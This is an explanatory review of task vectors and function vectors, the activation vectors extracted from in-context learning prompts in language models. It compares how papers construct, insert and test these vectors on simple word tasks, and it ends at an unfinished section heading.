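# Task vectors and function vectors: why their definitions conflict and what would settle the disputes

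## How a model picks up a task from examples, and the words used for it

Task vectors and function vectors are lists of numbers that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity while it processes worked examples of a task. When researchers insert such a vector into another run of the same model, on a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported this effect with a vector taken from one of the model's hidden states. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported it with a vector built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Other constructions followed, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) remarks that the competing notions have sometimes led to contradictory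 results. The confusion arises partly because different papers use the same name for different objects.

### One prompt, followed through the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes longer text by repeating that step. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model gives "slow" a high probability, although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites.

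In-context learning is the ability to perform a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Each worked pair, such as "hot → cold", is a demonstration, and the word to be completed, such as "fast", is the query. A zero-shot prompt, such as "fast →", contains the query but no demonstrations. It leaves the task open, since "slow" would be a sensible continuation but so would "faster" or a Spanish translation. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on queries it had answered correctly after ten demonstrations. When given those queries in zero-shot prompts, it got 5.5% right, averaged over six tasks. Even with ten demonstrations, models can often fail. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found that GPT-J reached 64.5% on antonyms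 and the newer Qwen3-4B reached 65.1%.

Inside the model every token has a vector, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Researchers also speak of the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds to the vector and does not write a new one. For the last token of the prompt, Todd and colleagues write the update in layer $\ell$ as

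$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a block that works on each token's vector separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so its final hidden state is the token's starting vector plus 28 perceptron outputs and 448 head outputs. A decoding step turns that sum into probabilities for the next token.

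Attention heads move information between token positions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes this operation as a weighted sum. A head at position $j$ gives each position $i$ up to and including $j$ a nonnegative weight $p_i$, and the weights sum to one. The head reads a value vector $v(x_i)$ from each of those positions and adds $\sum_i p_i\, v(x_i)$ to the hidden state at $j$. In the antonym prompt, position $j$ is the last arrow. A translation prompt ends with the same arrow, so any information about opposites or about "fast" in the arrow's hidden state must come through the heads. The last arrow is therefore an obvious place to look for a representation of the task.

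Finding task information in a hidden state does not show that it affects the output. The usual test for an effect is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. It lists four other names for the method, including causal tracing and causal mediation analysis. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". After a run on each, the model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in that context.

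Similarly, in the antonym case, an experimenter saves the hidden state at the last arrow of the full prompt, puts it in place of the one at the arrow in "fast →", and checks whether "slow" becomes likely. But the saved state may already contain the answer "slow", in which case the patch would move the answer rather than the task. Extraction therefore needs to separate the task from the query, and Hendel and colleagues use a dummy query to do this.

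### Two meanings of "task vector", and several of "function vector"

Ilharco and colleagues had earlier coined the phrase "task vector" for directions in the space of a model's weights. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say they "overload the term" because the motivation is similar. In the original sense, a task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before, element by element. Adding such vectors together can improve a model on several tasks at once. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still defines the term as this difference in weights.

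The term "task vector" is used for two very different objects, a difference of weights and a vector of activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weight difference has about eight billion entries, and applying it changes the model for every prompt. The activation vector has 4,096 entries and affects only the run it is inserted into. From here on, "task vector" means only the activation vector.

Researchers still use the two terms in different ways. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, treat "task vector" and "function vector" as synonyms, and average hidden states over the arrow tokens of many prompts. Yanaka and Yamamoto describe the two 2023 constructions separately, but call both of them function vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, cite both 2023 papers for a single "function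 vector". They sum head outputs as Todd and colleagues do, but for each prompt separately instead of averaging over prompts.

Other papers use "function vector" for different constructions. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) defines it as the difference between average hidden states with and without demonstrations. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) also subtract an average, but they take it from a sample of general training text. Adler and colleagues use the term for what remains of a head's output after they subtract a prediction based on its average behaviour. The meaning of "task vector" has also broadened. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it for whatever an extraction function returns from the demonstrations and the query, provided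 that one then adds the result to the zero-shot hidden state.

Two papers can thus report opposite results about "function vectors" without having measured the same thing. The names below go by construction.

| Name | Construction | Label in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state task vector | The hidden state at the last prompt token, in one layer | "Task vector" in Hendel and colleagues; "function vector" in Yanaka and Yamamoto |
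| Head-sum function vector | The sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads | "Function vector" in Todd and colleagues |
| Mean-difference vector | The average hidden state with demonstrations minus the average without them | "Function vector" in Nadaf |

Researchers find a trained task vector by optimising it to improve the model's answers, rather than reading it from activations. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of attention heads that researchers choose because they represent a relation similarly across prompt formats.

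### An accounting of the hidden state

To compare these constructions it helps to split the hidden state at the last token into four terms:

hidden state = shared part + task part + part due to the current token or query + remainder

The shared part is the same for all prompts with a given layout, while the task part varies with the task. Yan and colleagues use a split of this kind, into a global mean, a task vector, a token encoding and a residual. Song and Zhong (2023) had earlier divided hidden states by position and context in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They compare the procedure to analysis of variance, the statistical method that breaks measurements down into an average effect for each factor.

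As an invented example, suppose that one entry of the hidden state at the last arrow is 11 for antonyms with the query "fast" and 7 for antonyms with "tall". For Spanish translation, the same two queries give 5 and 3. The overall average, 6.5, is the shared part. Antonym prompts average 9, so the antonym part is +2.5. Prompts that end in "fast" average 8, so the part due to that query is +1.5. For the first prompt, the three parts add up to 10.5, which leaves a remainder of 0.5 from the actual entry of 11.

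Any four numbers would have balanced too, because the remainder is defined as whatever is missing. The split by itself therefore doesn't show how models work. It becomes informative when someone shows that the remainder is small, or that the task part alone changes the model's answers.

The task part depends on which tasks are compared. If a third task whose prompts average 15 is added to the example, the overall average rises to about 9.3 and the antonym part falls from +2.5 to about −0.3, even though the antonym prompts haven't changed. Averaging also cannot separate a task from its kind of query when no other task uses that kind. For example, if every query in the country-to-capital task is a country, and no other task uses countries, averaging cannot separate "name the capital" from "the last word was a country".

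A hidden state from a single prompt contains all four terms. An average over many antonym prompts still contains the shared part, so adding that average to a new run adds the shared part a second time. Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether this matters on GPT-J. At layer 15, adding plain averages gave 29.2% accuracy over six tasks, and first subtracting the mean of general training activations raised it to 45.7%. The gain did not appear at every layer, but a summary of the method might easily leave out the subtraction even though it can make this much difference.

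Subtracting a zero-shot average to get a mean-difference vector removes what prompts with and without demonstrations have in common. The vector keeps the task part and anything else that the presence of demonstrations changes. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this extra component can be real. In Qwen3 models, more demonstrations shifted the hidden states of the query's tokens in new directions, while a linear readout recovered the information they were tracking roughly as well as before. The models had to infer the layout of a graph from a walk over it, so the result applies to word pairs only by analogy.

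### What an extraction has to settle, and what it can show

Anyone who extracts a vector makes five decisions, whether or not the paper reports them.

1. The site, meaning which quantity to read, in which layer and at which token. Kharlapenko and colleagues read hidden states at the arrows in layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B; Todd and colleagues read 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, at the last token only.
2. The prompts: how many demonstrations, in what layout, and which prompts to discard. Todd and colleagues keep a prompt for extraction only if the model ranks the right answer first.
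3. The arithmetic. One can use a single run or an average, and can subtract nothing, a zero-shot average or a general mean.
4. The insertion. Hendel and colleagues replace a hidden state, whereas Todd and colleagues add to one. Layer and strength matter too: Nadaf tries multipliers from 0.5 to 5 and reports the best accuracy over all strengths and layers.
5. The test, which fixes the prompts that receive the vector and what counts as a correct answer. Todd and colleagues report 57.5% for GPT-J with the vector on zero-shot prompts, but that is a share of the queries it can answer with ten demonstrations, not of all queries.

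Papers then use the results as evidence for four claims, which they often conflate. Sufficiency is the claim that inserting the vector makes the model perform the task. Reliance is the claim that the model's ordinary performance, with demonstrations in the prompt, depends on the vector or on the components that write it. Sufficiency does not imply reliance, because a model might respond to an inserted vector and yet reach the answer by another route when the prompt contains demonstrations. Testing reliance therefore requires removing the vector or those components from an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues make both claims in one sentence of their introduction, which says that erasing the heads makes in-context learning collapse and that injecting the heads' summed output induces the task.

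Another claim is that the vector is the same across formats. This can mean that a vector taken from one prompt layout works in others, which Todd and colleagues show. It can also mean that different ways of specifying the task produce the same vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts function vectors from written instructions and finds that they share only a few top attention heads with those from demonstrations.

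The remaining claim is that the vector can be read. Researchers usually do this by applying the model's output step to an intermediate vector and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. Hendel and colleagues found "English" among the top tokens for their French-to-English vector. Nadaf looked for the correct answer in zero-shot hidden states, across 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 combinations, the inserted vector worked although the answer was not readable at any layer, and in 3, the answer was readable but the vector failed. Nadaf's vectors decoded to incoherent tokens even when they steered the model with more than 90% accuracy.

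## Taking the vector from the hidden state

Hendel and colleagues think the model first infers the task from the demonstrations and then applies it to the query, so they take their vector from the hidden state at the last arrow of the prompt. Later methods still use the hidden state, but they change the prompts, the arithmetic or the way of finding the vector.

### Two stages and a dummy query

Let $S$ stand for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T([S,x])$ for the model's answer to a prompt that contains both. The claim is that

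$$T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

$\mathcal{A}$ computes a vector $\theta$ from the demonstrations alone, and $f$ produces the answer from only the query and $\theta$. The idea comes from statistical learning theory, in which a learning algorithm uses training data to choose one function from a fixed family. Here, each $\theta$ defines one function, and the demonstrations determine which one is chosen.

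A language model could instead compare the query with every demonstration and adapt the answer from the most similar one, as a nearest-neighbour method does. A summary of the demonstrations computed before the query would then not be enough. The equation is also trivially true if $\theta$ may contain all the demonstrations, so it is informative only if $\theta$ is small. For LLaMA 7B, $\theta$ is a single vector of 4,096 numbers, taken at one token in one layer.

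An ordinary run can't test the claim, because every layer at the last arrow has access to both $S$ and $x$. The early layers might mix the query into $\theta$, and the later layers might use the demonstrations directly. Hendel and colleagues prevent both by splitting the computation over two runs.

1. They give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query $x'$. If the demonstrations pair foods with colours, the prompt might end in "Plum →". They save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$, and this is $\theta$.
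2. They start another run on the real query alone, "Corn →".
3. After layer $L$ of that run, they replace the hidden state at the arrow with $\theta$, and the remaining layers produce the answer.

The later layers can now get the task only from $\theta$. But $\theta$ comes from a run that never contained "Corn", so those layers have to read the query from its own position through their attention heads. The experimenters also tried to keep the query out of $\theta$ more directly, by stopping the heads from reading it. This worked poorly, and they do not explain why. Perhaps an arrow with no visible input before it produces a state unlike any that the later layers normally receive.

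The layer $L$ is a free parameter, so Hendel and colleagues tried each layer on a development set of reserved examples and kept the most accurate one. All the models peaked at a similar intermediate layer, although the LLaMA models alone range from 32 layers to 60. This fits the two-stage account, because if the replacement comes too early, the state doesn't yet encode the task, and if it comes too late, few layers remain to fetch the query and apply the task. However, the peak only shows where the replacement reduces accuracy least, not that the model itself finishes inferring the task there.

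### How much accuracy the vector keeps

The tests covered 18 tasks in four groups: algorithmic (such as giving the next letter of the alphabet), translation, linguistic (such as plurals and antonyms), and factual knowledge. The models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Averaged over tasks, the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy each model reached with demonstrations. Without the vector or demonstrations, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

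Individual tasks vary a good deal around these averages, as a few of the results show.

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-J, antonyms | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-J, next letter | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-J, to lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
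| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The past-tense result is the clearest success, since the model almost never produces a past tense unprompted and almost always does with the vector. The list result shows very little, because LLaMA 30B names the first item even without the vector. On the next-letter task, GPT-J did better with the vector than with the demonstrations. This is a problem for the equation, which requires both sides to give the same answer to each query, including the same wrong answers. Hendel and colleagues compare accuracies, but two procedures can be equally accurate and still disagree on many queries.

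The choice of test items also matters. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) implemented the same vector for GPT-J and got 29.6% on antonyms, compared with 68% in the original result. Its baseline without demonstrations was 2.3%, compared with 43% in the original. The original antonym task uses only adjectives, whereas Saglam and colleagues use adjectives, nouns and verbs. The two set-ups may differ in other ways too, but an accuracy for "antonyms in GPT-J" is hard to interpret without the word list and the baseline.

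To test whether the later layers ignore the demonstrations, Hendel and colleagues put demonstrations of one task back in the prompt and replaced the state at layer $L$ with the vector for a conflicting task that takes the same kind of input. The model followed the vector 77% of the time when the demonstrations gave the next letter and the vector was for uppercase, 78% when the demonstrations gave the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, and 95% when the demonstrations gave the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form.

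This is good evidence that the later layers get the task mainly from the state at the arrow, even when they could attend to the demonstrations. But the replacement also erases the state that held the original task. Erasure might explain much of the result for the list pair, since LLaMA 7B gives the first item for 87% of lists even without demonstrations. It is harder to explain the verb pair this way, because models hardly ever produce the "-ing" form by default.

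### What remains in a single hidden state

The dummy query keeps the real query out of $\theta$, but $\theta$ is saved from a single prompt, so it includes a part due to the dummy query. In the invented example, a vector from the "fast" prompt would contain 11 and one from the "tall" prompt would contain 7, although both prompts show antonyms.

Hendel and colleagues argue that this trace is small. For each task, they extracted 50 vectors from LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Each task formed its own cluster. Distances within a task were also smaller than distances between tasks.

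Clusters of this kind could partly reflect the inputs, since vectors for the capital-city task might lie close together because their dummy queries are all countries. Tasks with the same inputs, such as past tense and "-ing" forms, give a fairer comparison. Vectors that lie close together may still differ in effect. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) reports that the accuracy of the hidden-state task vector depends on the demonstrations and dummy queries, and varies widely on zero-shot prompts.

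*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* combines the states at all the arrows of a prompt and then refines the result. This method raised average zero-shot accuracy over six datasets by 10.2% on Llama-2 and 5.9% on GPT-J.

Applying the model's output step to $\theta$ gives a further hint about its contents. For the previous-letter task, the ten highest-scoring tokens in LLaMA 13B include "alphabet" and "preceding", which never appeared in the prompt. In GPT-J, however, the vector for "-ing" forms yields "getting", "working" and "moving", which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. In Pythia 12B, the French-to-English vector yields "in", "and" and "m", yet it reaches 68% accuracy, while the more readable LLaMA 13B vector reaches 54%. So readability did not predict effectiveness even in the original results, and later work has found the same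 mismatch on a larger scale.

Among vectors taken from hidden states, the case that the model computes the vector itself is strongest for this one, because it occurred in an actual run. But that run ended with a different query, and the experimenters chose the layer based on accuracy. They also tested only one-token answers and tasks simple enough for one vector, and they acknowledge that longer outputs or multi-step reasoning may need something more complex.

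### Averaging and subtracting

Averaging over many prompts dilutes the trace of any single query. For a task $t$ with demonstrations $S_i$ and queries $x_i$, the average state after layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar h_\ell^{\,t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(S_i, x_i)$$

Todd and colleagues start with this vector, but it has only a modest effect on antonyms, so they look for a better one in the attention heads. Averaging keeps the shared part and the task part in full, along with any features common to all the queries. It shrinks whatever varies independently from prompt to prompt by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$, so 15 prompts reduce it about fourfold. No single run contains the average, so the model might respond to it differently than to the states that went into it.

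Subtraction deals with the shared part. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, write even the vector of Hendel and colleagues as a difference, $\theta = h_\ell(S,x') - h_\ell(x)$, which they then add to the zero-shot state $h_\ell(x)$. This looks like another method, but the two zero-shot terms cancel:

$$h_\ell(x) + \big[h_\ell(S,x') - h_\ell(x)\big] = h_\ell(S,x')$$

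Adding the difference $h_\ell(S,x') - h_\ell(x)$ to $h_\ell(x)$ gives $h_\ell(S,x')$, which is exactly the replacement in step 3 above. Adding the same difference to the hidden state of another query $z$ is not equivalent to replacement, because the sum $h_\ell(S,x') + h_\ell(z) - h_\ell(x)$ still contains information about $z$ that a replacement would have erased.

The mean-difference vector is such a reusable difference, with averages in place of single states:

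$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell(S,x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Nadaf estimates each average from 15 prompts, reads the state at the final token and adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to new prompts, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If both sets of prompts contain similar queries, the subtraction largely cancels both the query part and the shared part. It leaves only the change that demonstrations make to the task part.

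That change depends on how much the zero-shot prompt already conveys about the task. A bare "fast →" conveys almost nothing, but Nadaf's templates name the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is" or "antonym({X}) =". Subtracting the zero-shot average then removes much of the task information in the wording, and the vector holds what the demonstrations add to the instruction. With the vector, the six models scored between 84.5% and 100% on plurals, but these results cannot show that the vector would specify the task on its own.

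The models' own ability also mattered. For hypernyms (such as "animal" for "dog"), accuracy with the vector was 90.2% in base Gemma-2-9B and 8.5% in base Llama-3.1-8B. Across tasks, accuracy with the vector correlated with accuracy on the same prompts without it, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

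The experimenter computes a mean-difference vector by subtraction; the model never processes a prompt with and without demonstrations in the same run. The vector may still approximate something that the layers add in response to demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues compared a vector of this kind with the hidden-state task vector in their graph-tracking task and found the two nearly at right angles. However, they read the mean difference at the tokens of the query's walk and the task vector at the line break before the answer. The task vector also retains the shared part, which the subtraction removes. Either difference could produce a large angle even if the task parts agreed, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the representations are unrelated.

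### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced in-context vectors in 2023. The method starts from pairs of texts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, used pairs such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. For tasks like antonyms, both members of a pair contained the same question, followed by the right answer in one and a random string in the other. With $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ for the two texts in pair $i$, the difference at layer $\ell$ is

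$$d_{i,\ell} = h_\ell(p_i^+) - h_\ell(p_i^-)$$

The in-context vector for that layer is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. One multiplies it by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it at every token in every layer.

This recipe can produce different vectors. A principal component has no natural sign or length, so an implementation must choose both. The result also depends on whether the implementation first subtracts the average difference. If the task shifts all pairs by the same amount, subtracting the average would remove that shift, and the component would then describe how the pairs differ from one another.

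The layout and the question largely cancel within a pair, which leaves the differences between good and bad answers. These may include tone, length and vocabulary as well as the task. The hidden states come from the model, but no run in these pairs contains several demonstrations followed by a new query. An in-context vector therefore reflects a contrast the experimenter set up between texts, and is only indirect evidence of how a model summarises demonstrations.

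In-context vectors were sensitive to how the pairs were written. On a capitalisation task in Llama 2-Chat 7B, Brumley and colleagues got 25.9% with the original pair format, no better than the unmodified model's 28.8%. They got 66.5% with the random-string format and 97.1% with a head-sum function vector. In-context vectors did better than function vectors at rewriting negative reviews as positive, succeeding on 86.5% of the outputs varied enough to score, against 15.4%, though the text became much more repetitive.

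Published comparisons disagree about which construction is better for word tasks. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors performed better on all their word tasks, including antonyms and synonyms. Saglam and colleagues, who used GPT-J, found that in-context vectors performed better on 14 of 15 tasks in zero-shot prompts, also including antonyms and synonyms, although several of the margins were small. They attribute the advantage to using a separate vector for each layer. The studies differ in model and implementation, and neither varies one of these while holding the rest fixed, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown.

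### Trained task vectors

One can also skip extraction and search for a vector that works. Yang and colleagues freeze the model, add a vector $\theta$ to a hidden state in a zero-shot prompt and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the query $x$. For antonyms they train on 240 word pairs, use 160 more to decide when to stop, and test on 400 others.

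One experiment added each kind of vector at the last token of layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Over seven datasets, trained vectors averaged 83.49% accuracy, compared with 37.80% for the hidden-state task vector and 37.30% for the head-sum function vector. Ordinary prompts with eight demonstrations reached slightly under 80%. The gap of about 46 points between trained and extracted vectors partly reflects the choice of layer, since extracted vectors lose accuracy quickly in later layers. Trained vectors led at every layer, but they had learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the extracted vectors came from prompts with eight demonstrations each.

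Training also found vectors that work where extraction does not. At the fourth token of the prompt, trained vectors reached 78.39% and extracted ones under 3%. Yang and colleagues also compared their method with standard ways of fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative. A single trained vector reached 92.89%, while LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model's weights, reached 91.63% with twice as many trainable parameters. This is useful as engineering, but a trained vector is weak evidence about in-context learning because optimisation can find any input that the later layers respond to, whether or not demonstrations produce it.

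Yang and colleagues argue that their vectors nevertheless capture the essence of in-context learning, because they move hidden states along paths similar to those in ordinary runs with demonstrations. They compare the paths by measuring how well the states predict the label words or line up with them. A vector trained to produce those labels has to move the states toward them, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it appears.

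Their transfer test also suggests that the vector carries the labels. A vector they trained on SNLI, where the answers are "true", "maybe" and "false", reached 46.21% accuracy on RTE, where the answers are "true" and "false", and at most 1.30% on the five other datasets. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%. The vector evidently made the model use the right words, but the result doesn't show that it transferred the ability to choose between them.

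The same study tested how the vector's effect travels through the later layers. These layers contain many nonlinear steps, but the effect could still be approximately linear, in which case one matrix $W$ would satisfy

$$h_{\text{final}}(x;\theta) - h_{\text{final}}(x) \approx W\theta$$

for all queries. A single $\theta$ reveals what $W$ does in only one direction. The experimenters therefore added random noise, half as long as $\theta$, many times over, recorded the changes in the final state and fitted $W$ to them. They checked the fit on SST-2 by using $W$ to work out which vector should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". They scaled this vector to the length of $\theta$ and inserted it instead. It matched the trained vector's accuracy at most layers.

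The match supports linearity near $\theta$, where the noise samples lie. The substitute vector is designed to make both labels more likely, without regard to which one suits a given review, so the model must work that out from the review itself. On SST-2, then, a vector seems to need to do little more than specify which words to answer with. Antonyms require more, because the right answer changes with every query and the same shift $W\theta$ cannot supply it alone.

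The fitted matrix also helps explain why some effective vectors look meaningless when decoded through the output step. Yang and colleagues split $W$ into a rotation and a stretch. The vectors they trained for early layers decoded to unrelated tokens, but after the rotation they decoded to words from the task. For late layers, the rotation was slight and the vectors were readable without it.

Much of this transformation appears to happen in attention heads. Each head applies two fixed matrices to its input in sequence. Yang and colleagues passed the trained vector through those matrices for all later heads, added up the results and inserted the sum in place of the vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B but failed in three of the seven other models. In every model, switching off the 10% of heads that mattered most to the vector's effect hurt accuracy far more than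 switching off random heads.

Saglam and colleagues keep training closer to the model's own activity by building vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They average each head's output over prompts for a task and train only the weight given to each head. In GPT-J there are 448 of these weights, and the vector for each layer must be a combination of that layer's 16 average head outputs. This method reached 53.5% on antonyms, against 35.2% for a function vector made by summing head outputs. The model produces the head outputs when it processes demonstrations, but the weights still come from optimising its answers.

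## Building the vector from attention heads

When Todd and colleagues added the average hidden state to zero-shot prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model reached 24.3% accuracy on antonyms. To isolate the useful part of that state, they then looked for the few attention heads that bring in task information and summed only those heads' outputs.

### Choosing heads with scrambled prompts

The method starts by recording what each head writes when a prompt demonstrates the task. For a task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query. They average the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token:

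$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then need prompts that lack the task information. To get them, they keep the inputs and shuffle the answers, so that an antonym prompt might read "hot → small, big → short, tall → cold, fast →". The model runs on such a scrambled prompt $\tilde p$ twice, once unchanged and once with one head's output replaced by its average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. The causal indirect effect is the gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

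$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the replacement raises the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.14, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.04. The average indirect effect is the mean over the set $\tilde P_t$ of scrambled prompts for each task, and then over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks:

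$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\big[\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\big]$$

The heads with the highest values form a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and for translation differ only in those heads' outputs. Each selected head has a weight of 1, and the rest are left out. Saglam and colleagues instead trained a weight for each head.

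The scrambling affects which heads score well. A scrambled English-to-French prompt still shows the layout, the kind of input and a list of French words. A head that conveys only "the answer is a French word" can already do so on the scrambled prompt, so restoring its average output should change little. The selection therefore favours heads that respond to how inputs and answers are paired. A zero-shot prompt also lacks the French words, so the best heads for that setting may be different.

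Todd and colleagues computed each head's average indirect effect in GPT-J over 18 tasks, with 25 scrambled prompts per task. GPT-J has 448 heads, so this required about 200,000 patched runs. They excluded tasks on which the model, given ten demonstrations, did no better than always giving the most common answer. The effects were small. The strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

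They then had to decide how many heads to add together. In GPT-J, accuracy levelled off at about ten heads for most tasks but kept rising for some. They used 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), and 100 for Llama 2 70B, which is roughly 2 to 3% of the heads in each model. Adding a head usually makes the vector longer, so the levelling off could partly reflect the vector's length rather than the number of useful heads.

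The ten heads selected in GPT-J lie mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attend most to the answers in the demonstrations. Three of them also scored well as induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Several of the others did not show this pattern on random repeated tokens, so the selection finds more than induction heads.

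### A head that the average leaves out

Because the selection averages over tasks, it can drop a head that matters greatly for one of them. Suppose a model has three heads, with these invented effects on two tasks:

| Head | Antonyms | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.02 |

If the experimenter keeps two heads, they will be A and B. The antonym vector then omits head C, although C affects antonyms twice as much as A does. Selecting heads by their effect on antonyms alone would have kept A and C.

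A small change to the numbers produces the opposite error. If head C's effect on translation were −0.02, its average would be 0.05 and it would replace head B. The translation vector would then include a head that makes the right translation less likely.

The problem may be mild for the tasks that Todd and colleagues used, since they found that largely the same heads had strong effects across tasks in GPT-J. But performance on some tasks kept improving beyond ten heads, as one would expect if the average had left out useful heads. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting heads separately for each task and model. The drawback is that two of their vectors can differ because they come from different heads, not just because the heads' outputs differ.

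### What the summed outputs achieve

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them at the last token, in a layer about a third of the way through each model. The six main tasks were antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Zero-shot: without → with vector | Scrambled: without → with vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
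| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, but including the other queries made little difference in GPT-J. If an answer has several tokens, only the first has to be right.

The scrambled results are higher partly because the task is easier. GPT-J gets 39.1% of scrambled prompts right without any vector, presumably because they still show what kind of word to answer with. The zero-shot results test more strictly whether the vector contains enough information on its own. Zero-shot accuracy also varies between tasks. In a separate analysis of GPT-J, it was 83.2% with the vector for capital cities and 19.7% with the one for past tenses. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. For a few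 tasks, including synonyms and sentiment, the vector had hardly any effect in GPT-J.

In the same comparison, adding GPT-J's average hidden state gave 79.5% on scrambled prompts but only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. Some of the gap between 9.5% and 57.5% probably comes from the choice of layer, since Jorgensen and colleagues got 29.2% from plain averages at layer 15. The rest may arise because the sum omits the arrow's starting vector, all the perceptron outputs and the outputs of 438 of the 448 heads. The sum still contains whatever the ten selected heads output on every prompt with this layout, because the method averages their outputs without subtracting anything.

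These results are good evidence that $v_t$ is sufficient to make the model perform many simple tasks, but weaker evidence that the model itself computes $v_t$. This is because the experimenter averages head outputs over 100 different prompts and adds outputs from heads in several layers to a single layer, although adding each output in its own layer works about as well on average. The experiments do not test whether the model relies on $v_t$.

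### One vector per task or one per prompt

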